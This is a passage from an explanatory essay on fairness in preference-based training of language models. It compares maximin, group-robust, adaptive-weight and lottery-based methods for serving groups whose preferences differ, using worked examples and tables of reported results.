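The average in step 3 covers all prompts and responses, so good answers to some of a group's prompts can make up for bad answers to others. The earlier argument about average limits applies here too, so if the developer can mix policies freely, the maximin policy also maximises some fixed-weight sum of the groups' averages. In the three-response example, the weights are equal and the coin toss is one of several policies that tie for the highest sum.

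Chakraborty and colleagues simulated users with opposed tastes by giving GPT-4 different instructions. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, the latter worse than guessing. They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, for three pairs of groups. The table gives the average rate at which each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

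| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward model, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The minority gained a lot and the majority lost nothing. But MaxMin-RLHF differs from the other methods both in fitting separate reward models and in maximising the lower average. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the plain average of the two reward models, so much of the gain may come from predicting each group's preferences better. Each pair of groups also had only 50 test prompts.

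Step 3 also compares reward levels across different reward models, but labellers' comparisons don't determine those levels. If one group's reward model happened to score everything 5 points higher, the algorithm might never choose that group as the worst off.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing losses instead of rewards. It adapts direct preference optimization, whose loss measures how badly the policy fits a group's choices and depends only on differences between responses. After sampling a comparison, the algorithm raises the weight of the group it came from, and raises it more if the loss was high. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and uses the group's weight to set the size of the model's update. A correction for group size keeps small groups from falling behind just because they supply less data.

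A high loss doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group's members split evenly over every pair of responses, its average loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69, while a group whose members all agree can have a loss close to zero. The algorithm may therefore keep raising the weight of a group that no policy could fit better.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's label to the prompt, so the model can give a to group 1 and b to group 2, and both score 1. They show that the ideal policy is the same under the worst-group objective as under the ordinary one. The worst-group objective makes a difference only because a real network uses the same parameters for everyone. Adding the label requires the service to know each user's group and to treat people according to it.

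The method was tested on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small open model. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the loss for the country the model fit worst and narrowed the gap between countries. For each question, the training data treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response, so a country that split 51 to 49 looked the same as one that was unanimous.

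### Weights that follow a group's record

Updating only on the worst group ignores what the model could learn from the other groups' scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) proposed weights that adapt to each group's past scores, and *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) developed the idea further. In both papers, the groups keep their data private and send only scores to a central server.

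The model predicts how a group would answer a survey question, either by writing out the share of the group that would choose each option or by ranking the options. A separate predictor estimates each group's true answers, and the score measures how closely the model's response matches those estimates. APPA then combines the groups' scores.

1. It keeps a record h for each group, equal to 80% of the old record plus 20% of the group's latest mean score.
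2. It gives each group a weight α proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), so a lower record means a higher weight. The weights sum to one.
3. The reward for a response is log[(1/N) Σ exp(α · r)], where r is a group's score and the sum covers all N groups. If the groups' scores are already almost equal, the reward is their plain average.

The push towards equality comes from the changing weights, not from the formula in step 3. If two groups each have a weight of 0.5, the formula gives a reward of 0.28 for scores of (1, 0) and 0.25 for scores of (0.5, 0.5). In the three-response example, if group 1's record has reached 0.6 and group 2's is 0.4, group 2 has 88% of the weight and b earns the highest reward. If b then raises group 2's record above group 1's, a earns the highest reward instead. Training thus encourages the model to alternate between a and b, and never to settle on the compromise.

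Srewa and colleagues measure equality with a fairness index, the average over questions of 1/(1 + (s/m)²), where m is the mean of the groups' scores on a question and s is their standard deviation. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure, known as Jain's index, but mainly to compare kinds of data, such as helpful and harmless examples, so a model could score perfectly on that version and still treat some people badly.

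The index is an ex post measure because it is calculated separately for each question. In the three-response example, it is 0.5 for always giving a, 0.5 for the coin toss and 1 for c. Srewa and colleagues also report the lowest group average, an ex ante measure, which is 0 for a, 0.5 for the coin toss and 0.4 for c. The compromise, c, is therefore fairer than the coin toss by the index but less fair by the lowest group average.

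Gemma-2-2B's results on predicting shares for different countries show this difference. The lowest group average was almost the same whether training used the average score (0.812) or the lowest score on each question (0.808), but the fairness index was 0.970 with the average and 0.9995 with the lowest score. These values correspond to spreads between countries of about 18% and 2% of the mean score on a question. Most of the differences on individual questions cancelled out in the countries' averages.

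The ranking task was harder. The first four rows below are for countries, with Gemma-2-2B, and the last four are for US demographic groups, with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Groups and training | Mean score | Lowest group average | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, before training | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.827 |
| Average of the groups' scores | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.854 |
| Lowest score on each question | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.873 |
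| APPA | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.891 |
| US groups, before training | 0.364 | 0.231 | 0.629 |
| Average of the groups' scores | 0.475 | 0.270 | 0.650 |
| Lowest score on each question | 0.434 | 0.294 | 0.679 |
| APPA | 0.499 | 0.285 | 0.721 |

APPA's reported improvement of up to 28% for the worst-off group compares its lowest country average, 0.461, with the 0.359 reached by training on the average score. The improvement over the original model, which scored 0.434, is only 6%. An earlier stage of fine-tuning, on the most common answer to each question, had cut the lowest country average to 0.329, and training on the average score recovered only part of that loss. APPA also had a higher mean than the method that maximises the mean, so its advantage must come partly from smoother training as well as from a fairer criterion. In the US data, training on the lowest score for each question protected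 the worst-off group slightly better than APPA did, but gave a considerably lower mean.

### What group averages miss

A group's average can hide harm to its members, just as an overall average can hide harm to a group. In case 2 of the thousand-prompt example, policy Q gives one user an average of −3 and everyone else 0.85, while policy P gives everyone 0.80. If the unlucky user belongs to a group of n people, that group averages 0.85 − 3.85/n under Q. Maximin over group averages therefore picks P if the group has 10 people, since its average under Q is 0.465, but picks Q if the group has more than 77, since its average is then above 0.80.

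Smaller groups would reveal more of this harm, but their averages are less reliable. Suppose 20 groups all have a true average of 0.5, and random error gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 0.31, so a developer who trains for that group is mostly responding to noise.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) face the same limit with a different method in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. They train a reward model whose expected agreement with labellers' choices must be about the same for every category of a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. Their guarantee includes an error term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples from the smallest category. The term is ten times as large with 100 examples as with 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for the small groups it is most meant to protect.

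Someone also has to define the categories. In the framework of Choi and colleagues, the designer decides which attributes may affect the result and which should not. A tutoring service might adapt its advice to a student's age but not to their gender. The US groups in APPA's tests include men, conservatives, Protestants, white people and Southerners, and one person can belong to all five. A person who fits none of the chosen categories has no score that training could raise. Two developers with the same data and criterion could protect different people if they divide the population differently.

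MaxMin-RLHF clusters users by their choices, so it doesn't need official categories. But Chakraborty and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at two, which matched the simulated population. If a real population had a third, much smaller group, the algorithm would have to cluster that group's members with people who disagree with them.

Even if the groups and scores are perfect, maximin can require very large sacrifices. Suppose 99% of users belong to one group and 1% to another.

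| Policy | Large group | Small group | Mean over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.896 |
| G | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.520 |

Maximin picks G, which takes 0.38 from each of 99 people to give 0.01 to one. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and offer a version that blends worst-case and average performance. If the blend is λ times the lowest average plus (1 − λ) times the mean, G wins only if λ is above 0.974. A little weight on the mean therefore rules out the most extreme sacrifices, but the developer has to justify the choice of λ.

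### Matching a population's answers

Another way to respect a minority is to give its preferred answer some of the time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a population where just over half prefer one response and just under half prefer another. Without a drift penalty, standard RLHF always gives the more popular response. If a few people change their minds, it always gives the other one.

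The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. If 60% of people favour one response and 40% another, the model gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. In the three-response example, this rule is the fair coin toss between a and b.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different kind of lottery. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. If we draw one response from it and one from any other distribution, then ask a random person to choose between them, the maximal lottery's response wins at least half the time, counting ties as half a win.

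Despite its name, it often involves no randomness. In their example, a model must name a favourite colour on behalf of five people. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| Rule | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, no drift penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 0% | 60% |

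Standard RLHF picks red because red wins the most comparisons overall (7 out of 10, compared with 6 for blue). The maximal lottery picks blue because a majority prefers it to each alternative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained small models on simulated comparisons and got both results, each with a probability close to 100%. The models split their answers about equally among the three colours only when the majorities formed a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red.

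A maximal lottery therefore settles disagreements between majorities. It doesn't give minorities a fair chance, since the two people who prefer red would never get it, however often they asked.

Kim and colleagues prefer proportionality, but comparisons between pairs of responses don't show how many people rank each response first, only an upper limit on that number. If 40% of people prefer red to blue, at most 40% can have red as their favourite. For each response, Kim and colleagues find the lowest share of people who prefer it to any one alternative, then set its probability in proportion to that share. In the colour example, the shares are 40% for red, 0% for green and 60% for blue, so the rule gives the same probabilities as random dictatorship.

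It is less exact in the three-response example. In each pair of responses, half the population prefers one and half prefers the other, so a, b and c each get a probability of one third. Nobody ranks c first, but the comparisons are also consistent with some people doing so. Each group's expected score is 0.467, which is between the scores for c and for the coin toss.

Proportional choice also tends to select less popular options. In a test with 20 films and the rankings of 1,297 people, standard RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional rule's choice. Under the proportional rule, every film's probability of being chosen was at least 49% of its share of first choices, while under RLHF some films had no chance of being chosen. Results with a language model were weaker. When Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to name colours,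 the minimum fell from 49% to 9%. On ordinary instructions from two groups that wanted different levels of expertise, it was 14%, barely better than the 13% from direct preference optimization.

### When is a random answer fair?

Language models already generate text partly at random, but that doesn't make their answers fair lotteries. Under the standard objective, two responses with equal scores keep the odds they had in the starting model. If that model produced response a nine times as often as response b, the trained model would too, even if the two groups were the same size.

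A lottery is also fair only if the people involved have equally good claims. Two people who want a poem in different styles do, but a person who prefers a false answer has no comparable claim to hear it. If 30% of labellers prefer a mistaken explanation of how a medicine works, a proportional policy gives that explanation to 30% of the people who ask. In the therapy simulation of Williams and colleagues, 2% of users rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. A policy that matched this proportion would encourage the habit in 2% of conversations, including conversations with people who wanted honest advice.

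One remedy is to limit the lottery to responses of similar quality. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) applies this idea to selecting candidates based on reviews. Drawing uniformly from all candidates ignores quality, while always taking the top scorers lets a tiny change in one review decide the result. Under the paper's rule, a candidate's chance of selection rises linearly with estimated quality between limits of 0% and 100%. A model that followed a similar rule would choose almost evenly between two good poems and never give the mistaken explanation. But the quality score would have to measure accuracy and safety, not just popularity.

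It also matters how many people receive the same answer. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) considers a single text that must represent a whole group. It evaluates a text chosen with certainty by the welfare of the person who likes it least. For a lottery over texts, it uses the ex ante core, which rules out any lottery that some coalition could improve on with its proportional share of the decision. In the three-response example, group 1 is half the population, so using its share of the decision on response a would give it 0.5. It could therefore object to c, which gives it 0.4, but not to the coin toss, which gives it an expected 0.5. After the toss, however, everyone receives the same text, and half of them get nothing from it.

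In a private chat, the model can toss a separate coin for each user, and giving b to one user doesn't stop another from getting a. The model tosses the coin because it doesn't know who is asking, whereas Diamond's coin was used to ration a good that only one person could have.

Regenerating changes the objection that the loser of a fair coin toss could always demand another, because a user who dislikes an answer can try again without taking anything from anyone. If responses a and b are equally likely, a user who wants a has a 75% chance of seeing it within two tries and a 94% chance within four. Regenerating helps only people who can recognise a better answer, so someone who receives a plausible medical error may never try again. It also weakens protection against rare harmful answers, because a user who wants a harmful response that the model gives 2% of the time has a 64% chance of getting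 it within 50 tries.

Random outcomes also even out for a single user who sends many prompts like the one in the example, if the model tosses a new coin each time.

| Prompts from the user | Chance that the user's average is below 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.8% |

After 100 prompts with the coin toss, nearly everyone does at least as well as they would have done with c. A policy that always gave a would leave half the users with an average of zero. So someone who judges only final results could still prefer the coin toss, if they evaluate each user's whole experience. If everyone sends just one prompt, both policies satisfy about half the users, and they score almost the same on an ex post criterion that ignores which users are satisfied.

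A system could reduce the remaining luck by taking past results into account. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for simpler decision-making agents in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adjusting the probability of each action according to the rewards each party has accumulated so far, to make expected totals more equal. They argue that averaging welfare over outcomes can't ensure fairness, but this assumes that fairness concerns expectations, while someone who picks c cares about equality in each result.

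Taking turns makes less sense in a private chat. If the system remembers that a user liked a and disliked b, it can choose a for that user every time.

A model with no such memory can ask. If a clarifying question leaves each user 0.1 worse off in time and annoyance, and the model then gives the right response, both groups get 0.9. That is better than a, b, c or any lottery over them by all three criteria. *When to Ask a Question* finds that the information gained by asking becomes more valuable as aversion to inequality increases, and that under maximin the best response may depend on the preferences of the least likely user. A model that followed maximin without asking could therefore give almost everyone a worse answer to protect a kind of user it probably isn't talking to.
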